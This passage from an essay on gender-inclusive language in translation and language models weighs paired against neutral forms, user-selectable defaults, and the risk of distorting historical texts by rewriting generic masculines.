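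Readability is a weaker objection for whole texts than for single sentences. The German press sample suggests that few words would change in a whole text. But half the words in the French sentence about readers changed, and repeated pairs can be tiring to read in a sentence that mentions several groups.

Much of the public opposition concerns asterisks and similar signs. The official rules in Bavaria and France allow naming both genders, so a developer could use paired forms there without the contested spellings.

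Many researchers who build these tools do not want to impose a form. Sun and colleagues want people to be able to use the pronouns they prefer, and Savoldi and colleagues present their neutral translations as one option among several. A setting that lets users choose masculine, paired or neutral wording would respect their preferences better than a rewritten corpus, which fixes one form for everyone and is hard to undo after training.

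A user setting for gendered forms does not end the dispute, because the developer must still choose the default and most users never change it. Leaving the model as it is is also a choice, since post-training already shapes its style in many other ways. The case for a paired or neutral default is strongest in texts that address people directly, such as job advertisements, because a woman reading one may wonder whether it includes her. The case is weakest when the system reports what somebody else wrote.

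### Archives and historical translation

Rewriting old documents in neutral language would falsify historical evidence. A copy of the Reform Act of 1867 with "person" in place of "man" would record a right to vote that the judges in *Chorlton v Lings* denied to women. Training historical language models such as TypewriterLM on a neutral corpus would also remove the generic "he" that a historian might want to study.

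Replacing a masculine noun with a paired form can distort a text more than replacing it with a neutral one. One of the test sentences for *GeNRe* concerns a debt that the Swedish king Gustav Vasa owed in 1531 to the merchants (*marchands*) of Lübeck. A suitable neutral noun would leave open whether any of them were women, as the French masculine does, but the pair *les marchands et les marchandes* would mean that some were.

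Translators of historical texts need knowledge that the sentence may not contain. "The senators" in an English history of ancient Rome were men, so the right Italian translation is *i senatori*, used as a specific masculine. A system that treats a noun as neutral whenever there is no "he" or "she" would wrongly replace it with a neutral form. A system could also make the reverse mistake and treat masculine nouns as referring only to men, for example in a medieval law about neighbours that may well have applied to women.

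Editors can keep the original wording and store their interpretation separately, marking each masculine noun as generic, specific or unclear, much as the annotators of the German press texts did. They could correct a mistaken label without changing the original text. Developers could then make a training copy, labelled as rewritten, that changes only the generic cases.
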